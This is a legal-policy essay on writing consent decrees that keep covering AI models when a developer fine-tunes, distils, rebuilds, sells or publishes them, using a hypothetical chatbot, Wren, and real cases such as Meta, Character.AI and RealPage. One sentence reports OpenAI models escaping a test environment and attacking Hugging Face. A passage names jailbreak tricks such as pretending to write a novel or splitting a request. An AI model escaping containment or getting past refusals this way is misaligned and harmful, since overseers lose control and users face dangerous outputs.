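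A decree can also cover every model that the developer builds from a covered one. The closest existing examples are FTC orders about data, two of which *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes. In 2022, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss program for children, had to destroy specified children's data and every model or algorithm they had built with data from children under 13. Another order required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to destroy models built from users' biometric information. Renaming a model would not have exempted it, because coverage depended on how the company had made it.

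Defining covered models by their descent from Wren 4 suits fine-tuning and distillation, which can pass an old model's faults to a new one. But this definition excludes a model that Ardley trains from scratch on fresh data, even if Ardley sells it to the same people under the same name. The definition can also cover too much. Developers use older models to write training examples, grade answers and produce code for newer ones, so within a few generations Ardley's spam filter might descend from Wren 4. The parties would need a cutoff, such as a minimum share of training examples that came from Wren 4.

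The other weakness of a decree based on descent is that descent is hard to prove, because only the developer knows how it made the model. In its bankruptcy, the chatbot company Character.AI told a prospective buyer that it had records identifying, in material respects, the source of each model's training data. Jones urged a thorough review of those records before any sale. A decree based on descent would have to require the developer to keep such records from the first day, since nobody could reliably reconstruct them years later.

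### A line drawn by computing power or ability

Statutes tend to define covered models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill its sponsors have since revised, used the same threshold. Both count the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A developer knows the figure before release, and an auditor can check it against computing records.

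The compute threshold produces odd results for Ardley. It covers a fine-tuned Wren 4, because the original 2 × 10²⁶ operations still count. It doesn't cover the distilled model, which took a tenth of the required compute. Nor does it cover the new architecture, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even if that is the most capable model Ardley has made. Yet either uncovered model could easily comply with requests that Wren 4 refuses.

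As better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing, a fixed computing threshold gradually excludes more models. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* required an official in the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years and account for such advances, but the official could only raise it. Raising the threshold protects small developers from rules aimed at the largest ones, but keeping equally dangerous models covered would require lowering it. A decree could let either side ask the court to move the threshold up or down.

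The parties could instead define covered models by what they can do, for example by testing how well they break into computers. This is closer to the actual worry, but tests become outdated, and the developer may dispute what a result requires, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A capability threshold also does not suit Ardley's promise, because a weak model can give a child dangerous instructions as easily as a strong one.

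### Function and number of users

The consent judgment between Meta and 29 states covers "existing and future" versions of Facebook and Instagram. That wording prevents most disputes about successors, since a rebuilt Instagram is still a version of Instagram. A separate rule deals with services that Meta spins off, because a company could otherwise avoid the judgment by moving a popular feature into a new app. Harm to consumers depends more on who uses a product than on how it was built, and the judgment also uses a threshold of 5 million monthly teenage users and 30 minutes of use a day.

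A threshold like this can cover a service that nobody imagined when the parties signed. But the duties begin only after the service has become popular, so an app with 4.9 million teenage users would not be covered, however many hours they spent on it. The company also usually holds the data, and it may have to guess which users are teenagers. A decree that relies on a user count needs to specify who counts, how, and how often.

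The judgment excludes AI chatbots, which keeps it close to the states' social media claims. But Meta has put its AI assistant inside its social apps, so a teenager who talks to the assistant on Instagram is using a covered app and an excluded product at the same time. Lawyers may eventually argue over where the app ends and the assistant begins, much as they argued over Windows and its browser.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The Daily Journal reported that she worried about "backdoors" around the new parental controls but said she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak". If other judges are as reluctant to reopen a deal, lawyers will have to find the gaps in its definitions before they file it.

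After a trial, a judge can extend an order to a new kind of product without the defendant's consent, as Google's search case shows. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers, and Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. By the time he decided the remedy in September 2025, AI assistants had begun to compete with search, and he concluded that Google could use the same kind of contract to dominate that market too. His six-year judgment bars Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app.

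Mehta could do this because he tied the new product to the old misconduct, even though chatbots were not part of the market in which he had found a violation. The order covers how Google distributes Gemini, so it applies whichever model runs inside the app. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states cross-appealed. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A reversal could narrow what judges may impose after trial, but it would have less effect on what a developer can agree to in a settlement.

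### Whatever fills the role

The remaining method is to define covered models by the job they do. Ardley's decree could apply to "any model, or combination of models, that generates answers for users of Wren or of any service that replaces it". That wording would apply no matter who made the model or how. The table applies each definition to Ardley's six options, treating every option as a direct replacement for Wren 4. The user threshold of 1 million minors a month is hypothetical.

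| Change | "Wren 4 and its successors" | Descent from Wren 4 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Chat service with 1 million minors | Any model that answers Wren's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | Probably | Only if it learned from Wren 4's output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New architecture | Probably | Only if it learned from Wren 4's output | No | Yes | Yes |
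| Bought-in model | Arguable | No | Depends on the seller's figure | Yes | Yes |
| Several models | Arguable | Only the parts built from Wren 4 | Only the large parts | Depends on how Ardley counts users | Yes |

The entry on counting users can determine which models are covered. If Ardley counts by service, all 3 million minors count and the whole system is covered. If it counts by model, each of the five models has its own total. If only 400,000 minors a month ask health questions, the specialist health model would then fall below the threshold, although it is the model most likely to receive a question about self-harm.

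A definition by role covers all six replacements, but only because each serves Wren's existing users. Ardley could launch a companion app called Finch for a new audience and argue that Finch replaced nothing. Ardley might also say the original role no longer existed if Wren started as a chat assistant and became an agent that shops, books travel and manages bank accounts. Defining the role by the service and its users, instead of by a list of tasks, would avoid most disputes over such changes.

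Models under development have no users. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so neither a definition by role nor a user threshold would have covered them. A threshold based on computing power or capability is more useful for that kind of harm, because a developer can apply it during training.

A sensible decree would therefore combine definitions. Ardley's decree could cover any model that answers Wren's users, any other Ardley service that reaches a set number of minors, and, if the complaint supports it, any model in development above a computing threshold. This costs the developer more and gives lawyers more wording to dispute. The parties can limit the harm from disputes by agreeing that Ardley will treat a doubtful model as covered until the judge decides, the opposite of the discretion that Microsoft obtained in 2002.

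### When the company changes hands

Most decrees also list the company's "successors and assigns" among those they bind, as Microsoft's 2002 judgment did. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that those words do not by themselves extend an order to everyone they describe. A court order binds the parties, their agents, and people who knowingly act with them. Whether it binds a buyer depends on the buyer's connection to the seller and what the buyer knew.

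The planned sale of Character.AI shows why it matters which companies a decree covers. The company runs chatbots that play characters, including some that posed as therapists. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death, and it voluntarily restricted what minors could do. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it planned to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims and other interests, as bankruptcy law often allows.

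Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general intervened, warning that its restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's first draft contract for bidders included none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

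On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had offered $10 million. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the bidder had been a registered company for one day. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose the backer before he would approve the opening bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, an investment firm.

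Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the seller made the signed contract's promises about privacy, age checks and minors, and that these promises lapsed when the sale closed. The buyer committed to no safety rules after the sale. The contract also required that the court's order approving the sale impose no duties the buyer had not accepted.

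By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026). The states told the court that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state law requires. At their urging, the court had already ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman, whose review covers AI assets and the platform's operations (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

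Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) stated that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, and described the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. Excluding the existing accounts protects those minors' past conversations, but it does not restrict what the chatbots will do when other teenagers sign up or when the new owner replaces the models.

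If a decree had contained the restrictions on minors, the states could have pointed to a court order as well as to statutes, but that might not have settled whether the buyer was bound. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let American Airlines buy the bankrupt airline TWA without having to honor travel vouchers that TWA had promised flight attendants to settle a discrimination suit. The vouchers were a cost left over from TWA's past conduct, whereas a safeguard governs the buyer's own use of the product. A buyer has to obey the law like any other company, but it is less clear that it would inherit duties beyond the law that only the seller had accepted.

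To reduce this risk, the parties could write a decree that requires Ardley to notify the state before selling Wren and forbids a sale to any buyer that has not agreed in writing to be bound by the decree. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe offers a rough precedent. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had told customers that the same requirements would apply to anyone who bought their data. The winning bidder, a nonprofit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki, agreed to keep the privacy policies.

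A clause binding companies that acquire a covered model should cover licenses as well as sales. Disney is paying Character.AI's estate $20 million for some of its legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property. If a similar deal included a covered model, two unrelated companies would have the right to use it, and a clause covering only the buyer of the business would not bind the licensee.

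### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights spreads it much further than any sale. Ardley remains bound by its decree, but the people who download the weights never agreed to it, and most have no connection with Ardley. No court order could recall the copies. If the decree covered every descendant of Wren 4, it would include thousands of models made by strangers, which neither Ardley nor the judge could control. The definition should cover only models that Ardley or its affiliates offer, operate or publish.

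The decree therefore has to treat publishing a model's weights as an event that triggers duties. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* gave the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer makes a model available that calls for a new risk assessment. Ardley's decree could borrow that idea and require notice to the state before any release of weights, even if the model had been available through Wren for a year and the model itself had not changed.

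Ardley could also use publication to get around the decree. It might publish the weights, close its own service and pay a hosting firm to run the same model for Wren's former users. If the firm knew about the decree, a judge could treat it as acting together with Ardley and hold both to the decree. The decree would not bind an unrelated firm that downloaded the weights and started a rival service.

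## Writing duties that do not depend on how the model is built

Once a decree covers the right models, it still has to state what the developer must do about them. The lawyers who draft it know the current model best, so they may be tempted to write its particular safeguards into the order, and a replacement is most likely to discard exactly those. Ardley, the imaginary developer of the chat assistant Wren, promised that Wren would not give minors instructions for harming themselves. The parties could write that promise as any of five kinds of duty:

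1. Prescribed technique: Ardley shall have human reviewers score Wren's answers during training, and shall run a named filter over every answer.
2. Performance threshold: Wren shall give self-harm instructions in no more than 2 of every 1,000 test conversations.
3. No-less-protective clause: Ardley may replace a safeguard only with one that is at least as effective.
4. Required procedure: before each release, an outside team shall test Wren and a named officer shall sign the results.
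5. Limit on training data or use: Ardley shall not train Wren on material from forums that promote self-harm.

### What survives a new architecture

If Ardley rebuilt Wren on a new architecture, the required filter, which reads Wren 4's internal activity, would not work on the new model. Ardley would have to break the order or keep a useless program running. Reviewers could still score answers by hand, but developers increasingly give that job to other AI models, and the order would hold Ardley to the older method. Ardley could also comply by scoring the answers and running the filter, even if the new model gave a 14-year-old the instructions that the case was about.

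The performance threshold would carry over unchanged, because it describes what Wren tells its users. Meta accepted this kind of duty in its 2022 settlement over housing advertisements, which set numerical limits on the results of an advertising system. But a threshold allows later models to get worse until they reach the limit. If Wren 4 fails in 1 of every 2,000 test conversations, a successor that fails in 4 of every 2,000 would fail four times as often and still comply with the decree.

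A no-less-protective clause would stop that slide whatever the model's design, provided someone measured the old safeguard before Ardley switched it off. The main objection is that the clause can discourage improvement, because if every gain becomes the new minimum, a cautious company has a reason not to make gains that nobody required. The parties can avoid this by always comparing a new model with the level of protection on the day the court entered the decree. Ardley could then lose some of its later improvements without violating the decree, but it would have less reason to avoid making them.

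A required procedure binds the company, so a change of model barely affects the duty. In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order banned the chain from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required safeguards for any automated system of this kind that the chain used, and required it to stop using any such system whose risks it could not control. Those terms also cover systems Rite Aid buys later. But a company can follow every step of a procedure and still get a bad result. Without a rule about what happens after a poor test, the outside team could find a serious fault in Wren, the officer could sign the report, and Ardley could still release the model.

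A limit on training data matters most when a developer trains a new model from scratch, because the developer then chooses its data again. The limit controls what goes into the model, and only indirectly what the model produces.

### Why an order has to be precise

The vaguest duties carry over most easily to new models. An order to "keep Wren safe for minors" would suit any model Ardley builds, but a judge could hardly enforce it. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. Courts generally hold consent decrees to the same standard, because a company should be able to tell from the order what would put it in contempt. The judge who refused to hold Microsoft in contempt in 1997 applied this idea to the undefined phrase "integrated products".

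Rule 65(d) also requires the order itself to contain the terms rather than refer to another document. A decree that only told Ardley to follow its published safety framework could be challenged on that ground, and Ardley could also rewrite the framework.

A court can overturn an order based on a duty to be reasonable, as *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows. Someone in the billing department of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a document containing personal details of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered the company to set up a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular.

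The court imagined how the FTC would enforce the order. At a contempt hearing, the agency's expert would testify that a reasonable program needed some extra measure, and LabMD's expert would testify that it did not. The order would not settle the question. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return with another missing measure, and the judge would end up designing the company's security through repeated hearings.

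A decree that required "reasonable safeguards" for Wren would risk a hearing like that after every change of model. The decision does not bind state courts, where Florida and the other states are suing OpenAI, but a developer's lawyers could cite it anywhere. A company that had agreed to the wording would be in a weaker position than LabMD, which fought its order from the start. But if the state sought contempt, the company could still argue that the wording was too vague to justify punishment.

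The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. Its 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company that had suffered a data breach, requires employees to log in with a second proof of identity that resists phishing. Because this specific technique might be out of date within a few years, the order also lets the company use another widely adopted method if the official in charge explains in writing why it is at least as secure.

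A numerical limit can be as precise as a requirement to use a particular technique, without depending on the model's design. But a limit of 2 failures in 1,000 means nothing without a test, and tests go out of date too. Typed questions from 2026 would reveal little about a later model that talks aloud with a child for an hour. The parties could fix the limit in the decree and let an independent body renew the questions each year. They would also have to state what the questions are meant to measure, or Ardley could object that a harder test had changed what it agreed to.

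### Meta's limits on mistaken ages

The consent judgment that Meta and the states signed in August 2026 relies heavily on numbers. Meta can apply stricter settings to teenagers only if it knows who they are. It can buy an age-checking method from a specialist firm or build its own. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* sets out the ceilings on the share of real teenagers whom each kind of method may take for adults:

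| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another firm, within a year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, first year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, second year | 5% | 10% |

Suppose Ardley accepted the same ceilings, and Wren had 2 million users aged 13 to 15 and 1 million aged 16 or 17. The ceilings would allow a bought method to treat 160,000 of these users as adults. They would allow a method of Ardley's own to treat 280,000 as adults in the first year and 200,000 in the second.

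The agreement requires tests on data not used in training. Otherwise a method could score well by memorizing the faces or accounts it had seen, then do badly with new users. The agreement also treats "functionally identical" technology equally, which should stop Meta from escaping a standard by renaming or rebuilding a method.

The ceilings depend on who made the method, though. If Meta replaced a bought method with its own, the permitted error for the youngest teenagers would rise from 3% to 5%, even after the second year. Meta is presumed to be complying when it uses a bought method, provided that an outside tester has certified the method and Meta runs it under the conditions the tester used. Meta's own methods carry no such presumption, and it has to oversee them continuously. The states seem to have accepted a higher error limit in exchange for a heavier burden of proof on Meta, but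 that burden does not help a teenager whom the software takes for an adult.

The definition of an error matters as much as the percentage. Meta's rate leaves out teenagers who deliberately get around the check, for instance by showing it somebody else's face. People often get past a chatbot's refusals by pretending to write a novel or by splitting a request into innocent pieces, and tricks that work spread quickly online. If a limit on Wren's answers also left out deliberate evasion, Wren could pass every test while thousands of teenagers used the same trick.

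New York's rules for social media, due to take effect in January 2027, treat circumvention differently by setting a separate requirement to detect 98% of attempts. They also set error limits for five age bands, from 0.1% for the youngest children to 15% at age 17. ComplexDiscovery warns against ranking one set of percentages above the other because New York's main accuracy figure leaves out inconclusive checks and refusals to provide data, while Meta's leaves out circumvention.

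For children under 13, Meta agreed to develop a new model and use its best efforts to reach an error rate no higher than the lowest that any qualifying commercial method has achieved. This standard can tighten as technology improves without anyone going back to court, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed ceiling because "best efforts" leaves room for excuses. Each year, Meta must set its own reasonably achievable targets for enforcement against under-13 accounts and explain any shortfall to the auditor. The whole duty lapses if Meta loses the states' promise not to sue over its use of children's data to build the model.

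### Replacing one safety feature with another

Section II.F.2 of the Meta agreement lets the company replace a safety feature with one that is at least as effective. A ten-year judgment needs something like this no-less-protective clause, because a feature designed for today's Instagram may make no sense on the 2034 version. But the section also excuses Meta if a replacement was reasonably designed but still turns out to be less effective.

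The excuse has a good argument behind it. Courts can find civil contempt without bad intent, as the judge did with EchoStar even though its engineers had spent a year on a redesign. A company that risked contempt whenever a new feature fell short would keep the old one for as long as it could. Test results also vary by chance, so a replacement that is exactly as good as the original will look slightly worse about half the time.

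In an AI decree, however, the excuse could leave the rule with little effect. Developers often cannot predict how a retrained model will behave, so a careful design is weak evidence of a safe result. Ardley could nearly always show that it had followed good practice. The state would then face the same problem as in LabMD's hypothetical hearing, where two experts disagreed about what was reasonable.

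Repeatedly excusing failures could also lower the standard. Suppose Wren's filter stops 90 of every 100 harmful answers, and a reasonably designed replacement stops only 80. If the next filter has to match only the one before it, 80 becomes the standard, and another excused failure could lower it to 70. Ardley would then be letting through three times as many harmful answers without ever having violated the order.

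The excuse protects the company from punishment, but it may also leave users with the weaker feature. A drafter can separate these two effects. Ardley's decree could spare the company a penalty for an honest mistake and still require it to restore the earlier level of protection within a few days.

### RealPage and the rule about training data

A federal antitrust judgment shows how a court can regulate what a model learns from. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing.

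Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may train its models on rival landlords' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. While running, the software generally may not use rivals' confidential data. RealPage also had to retrain any model whose training data broke the rules, and it may not impede landlords from rejecting a recommended price.

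These terms should outlast most changes of technology because they define training by what it does. "Model Training" means any process of analyzing data to create or adjust a model so that it predicts more accurately, whether through machine learning or ordinary statistics. RealPage would therefore still be bound if it replaced its present models with a large neural network. It also has to check the age of its lease data again for every new model, because leases in a copy of the database count as inactive if the copy was at least 16 months old when RealPage put that model into use.

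The definition may have a gap. A pricing model could learn by trial and error which recommendations bring in the most rent, without predicting anything. RealPage could then argue that this was not training to improve "the accuracy of the model's or algorithm's predictions". The argument would probably fail, because another term bars any new feature that relies on rivals' data in a manner inconsistent with the judgment. RealPage also agreed that a judge should interpret the terms in light of their purpose, which is to restore competition. The U.S. Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Armour* (1971) that a consent decree has no purpose of its own, which is a good reason to write one in. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that RealPage can be held in contempt for breaking any provision that is "stated specifically and in reasonable detail", as read in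 light of the purpose of restoring competition. A statement of purpose can therefore help a judge interpret a precise term, but it cannot make a vague one enforceable.

Future models face a stricter rule than the current ones. RealPage's three existing models may take account of which state a property is in, but any other model trained on rivals' confidential data may not distinguish between areas of the country at all. The usual danger is the opposite, that a new model escapes the old one's duties. The judgment identifies each existing model by its job, such as predicting whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment, so RealPage could plausibly claim the exception for existing models if it rebuilt one of the three from scratch. The Justice Department could plausibly object, because it describes the exception as one for RealPage's "current models".

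The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit, sent the Justice Department a critical commentary on its settlement with RealPage in February 2026 (American Antitrust Institute 2026), but a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement that May (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It lasts seven years, and the government can end it after four. States argue that the federal deal doesn't affect their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, confirmed that North Carolina's case was continuing. Renters who had sued separately in Tennessee won approval in October for settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

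A chatbot decree could use the same method to bar a developer from training on detailed material about making biological weapons. A model not trained on the material is less likely to reproduce it, and this would still hold if Ardley published the weights. But RealPage's terms don't cap rents, and a model trained on permitted data might still recommend high ones. Similarly, a model trained without weapons material might work out a dangerous step from ordinary chemistry, or retrieve it from a website while answering.

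Data can also reach a new model indirectly. If Wren 4 had learned from forbidden documents, a model distilled from its answers could learn the same information without being trained on the documents themselves. RealPage's judgment deals with a similar problem in its definition of a "Synthetic Curve", an artificial estimate of supply or demand. An estimate counts as synthetic only if RealPage made it without confidential data of any kind. Ardley's decree would likewise have to cover training material generated by a model trained on forbidden data.

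A limit on training data is hardest to apply to a model that Ardley buys, because another firm has already trained it. The government's settlement with Greystar, a large landlord that used RealPage's software, addresses a similar problem. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Greystar must accept a monitor whichever rent-setting product it uses, unless it obtains certification that the product complies with the limits on rivals' data, both in training and in use. Ardley's decree could require a similar certification from any firm that supplies Ardley with a model.

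### Two clauses for Wren

The following sample clauses state the result that Ardley must achieve and leave the method to the company. The numbers are hypothetical.

> Clause A. Ardley shall not offer Wren to minors if Wren gives instructions for self-harm in more than 2 of every 1,000 test conversations. Testers shall use conversations that were not used in training, run them through the service as users receive it, and include conversations in which users try to get around the safeguards.

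> Clause B. Ardley may change a model or a safeguard only if tests first show that Wren will protect minors from such instructions at least as well as it did on the day the court entered this decree. If the change later proves less protective, Ardley shall restore that level within 7 days or stop offering Wren to minors until it has done so. Ardley shall pay no penalty for the shortfall if it designed and tested the change with reasonable care.

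Clause B covers any change to a model, because a rule about replacing safeguards could miss the most ordinary case. When Ardley fine-tunes Wren 4 to improve its programming, the update may weaken refusals even though Ardley does not intend to replace any safeguard. The table applies both clauses to Ardley's six options, alongside a requirement to use human scoring and a named filter.

| Change | Prescribed technique | Clause A | Clause B |
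|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ardley complies, even if refusals weaken | Tests catch a large loss | Tests catch smaller losses too |
| Retraining | Ardley complies if reviewers score the new model | Same limit | New model has to match Wren 4's original level |
| Distillation | Unclear, since the small model learns by imitation | Same limit | Small model has to match the large one's original level |
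| New architecture | The filter may stop working | Same limit | Ardley has to make up for any filter it loses |
| Bought-in model | Depends on how the seller trained it | Ardley can test it without knowing how the seller built it | Ardley may have to add filters if it cannot retrain the model |
| Several models | Unclear which models need scoring | Tests have to follow the real routing | The whole service has to match the original level |

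The last row shows why Clause A specifies the service "as users receive it". Suppose four of Ardley's five models each fail in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations about self-harm, and the health specialist fails in 5. If testers gave each model the same number of conversations, the average would be 1.8 failures per 1,000 and Wren would pass. But if Ardley's software sends four fifths of such conversations to the specialist, the rate for users would be 4.2 per 1,000, more than twice the limit.

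Both clauses are burdensome. A developer that updates its model every week would have to test it every week. Exempting small updates would reduce the testing, but the decree would need to define "small" in a way that kept refusals from weakening gradually over many updates. Both clauses also depend on what counts as "instructions for self-harm". A refusal that names a method in passing would be a borderline case, so the decree should attach a grading guide with examples.

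### When the same failure rate does more harm

A fixed failure rate works tolerably well for self-harm but badly for help with weapons, because the harm from that help depends on how good the answer is.

Suppose Wren receives 20,000 requests a month for help making a biological or chemical weapon, and Wren 4 answers 0.5% of them, or 100. Wren 4 is weak in this subject, so perhaps 1 of the 100 answers would help someone who could not have managed with a search engine. Ardley then retrains Wren with two and a half times the computing power, and the new model also answers 0.5% of the requests. This time 40 of the 100 answers would help such a person, so the new model passes the same test while giving forty times as much dangerous help.

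To keep the figure at one helpful answer a month, the permitted failure rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.0125%, or 1 request in 8,000. The calculation divides the number of helpful answers the parties will tolerate by the number of requests multiplied by the share of answers that would help. The limit therefore has to tighten when the model becomes more capable, and also when more people ask. A third clause could build this in:

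> Clause C. Before offering a model through Wren, Ardley shall measure, with the safeguards switched off, what share of the model's answers about making biological or chemical weapons would help a person who had only a search engine. Schedule 1 permits a lower failure rate as that share rises. If Schedule 1 has no rate for the measured share, Ardley shall not offer the model until the parties agree on a rate or the court sets one.

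The last sentence makes delay the default when a model is more capable than anyone expected. Without it, Ardley could release the model first and argue about the number afterward.

Among Ardley's six options, Clause C would usually be lenient toward the small distilled model, which probably has less knowledge, and strict toward the retrained one. For the new architecture, testers would measure the model's ability directly, regardless of the computing power behind it. In a system of several models, they would have to measure each one, because a general assistant might refuse a request that a chemistry specialist would answer. The bought-in model is the hardest case, because a seller that provides access only over the internet may refuse to switch off the model's safeguards. Ardley would then need the seller to run the measurement and certify the result, much as Greystar needs a certification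 for its software.

A decree could contain this clause only if the complaint gave it a basis, and Ardley's case was about minors and self-harm. The phrase "would help" is also too vague to enforce by itself. Schedule 1 would have to define it, for example by listing the steps at which amateurs usually fail when making a weapon and counting an answer as helpful if it gets them past one.

A limit of 1 in 8,000 is also hard to verify, because testers would need about 24,000 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the model met it. For a still more capable model, the permitted rate might be too low for any practical test to confirm. Schedule 1 could then allow Ardley to offer the model only to customers whose identity and purpose the company had checked.

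## Meta's court-supervised advertising algorithm, 2022 to 2026

For four years, until 27 June 2026, a federal decree in New York on who sees housing advertisements required Meta to keep a machine-learning system within numerical limits. This is probably the closest existing example of a court holding such a system to a performance threshold.

### Who saw the housing advertisements

The Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination, including in advertisements. In March 2019, the federal housing department charged Meta, then called Facebook, with violating the act, and Meta chose to have a federal court decide the matter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) challenged three practices. Until at least 2019, advertisers could include or exclude users by sex, or by categories closely related to race and religion. A "lookalike" tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing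 customers, partly by using protected traits. Meta's algorithms then chose which members of an advertiser's audience would receive the ad.

The third practice was the hardest to correct. Suppose a landlord selects an audience of 200,000 people, half of them women, and pays enough to reach 5,000. Meta's algorithms favor the people they predict are most likely to click. If men have clicked more often on similar ads, most of the 5,000 may be men, although the landlord never asked for that. Meta could not correct this skew by removing a targeting option, because it came from what the algorithms had learned.

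Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. Meta earned that much from advertising about every half minute in 2021, so the value of the housing case was in the court order. By comparison, Meta's 2026 settlement over teenage users may cost it up to $17.1 billion, according to *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026).

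### Targets still to be agreed

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and build a new Variance Reduction System to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. Nobody yet knew how much the system could narrow that gap, and the agreement left the targets blank. The two sides were to meet every month while Meta developed the system, and to try to agree on targets by 16 December 2022.

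If the two sides failed to agree, the whole agreement would become void at the end of the year and both would return to their earlier legal positions. The U.S. Department of Justice warned that it would "proceed with the litigation" if Meta did not show enough change. Meta also had to put the system into operation before the government's release of its claims took effect. But failure would have hurt the government too, because it would have ended the duties that Meta had already accepted.

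Judge John Koeltl allowed a short extension, and on 9 January 2023 the parties told him they had agreed. Meta (2023) said it had worked on the system with the government for more than a year, so that work began well before the settlement.

An AI decree could also leave targets to be negotiated later when nobody knows at signing what a safeguard can achieve. The company would have an advantage in those negotiations because it would know its own system far better than the government did. A firm deadline, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, would offset some of that advantage.

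### Measuring the gap

The eligible audience for an ad was everyone who matched the advertiser's targeting choices and had seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. People who had seen more ads counted for more, so someone who had seen 600 had three times the weight of someone who had seen 200. The actual audience was everyone who saw the housing ad.

The parties measured the gap between them with the earth mover's distance. The name comes from imagining two piles of earth and asking how much someone would have to move to make one match the other. For groups like these, the calculation adds up the differences between the shares and halves the total. The figures in this example are invented:

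| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of the ad's views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, and the gap is half of that, 10%. If the ad had 10,000 views, Meta would have had to move 1,000 of them away from white users to close the gap, giving 800 to Black users and 200 to Hispanic users. Meta took users' sex from their profiles and estimated race or ethnicity from surnames and ZIP codes.

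The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the judge. The targets fixed the share of housing ads whose gap had to be within 10% and within 5%, but did not limit the gap for any single ad. The required shares rose in three stages. In each cell below, the first figure is for ads with more than 1,000 views, which are the vast majority, and the second is for all ads with at least 300.

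| Gap | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% / 80.6% | 87.2% / 84.8% | 91.7% / 90.2% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% / 68.5% | 79.1% / 73.4% | 84.5% / 78.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, within 10% | 72.2% / 69.7% | 76.1% / 74.0% | 81.0% / 80.1% |
| Race or ethnicity, within 5% | 54.3% / 48.5% | 57.5% / 52.6% | 61.0% / 56.8% |

Even at the last stage, 19% of the larger ads could have a racial gap above 10%, and those gaps had no upper limit. The targets also stopped rising after December 2023, when the decree had two and a half years left.

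### A correction outside the ranking model

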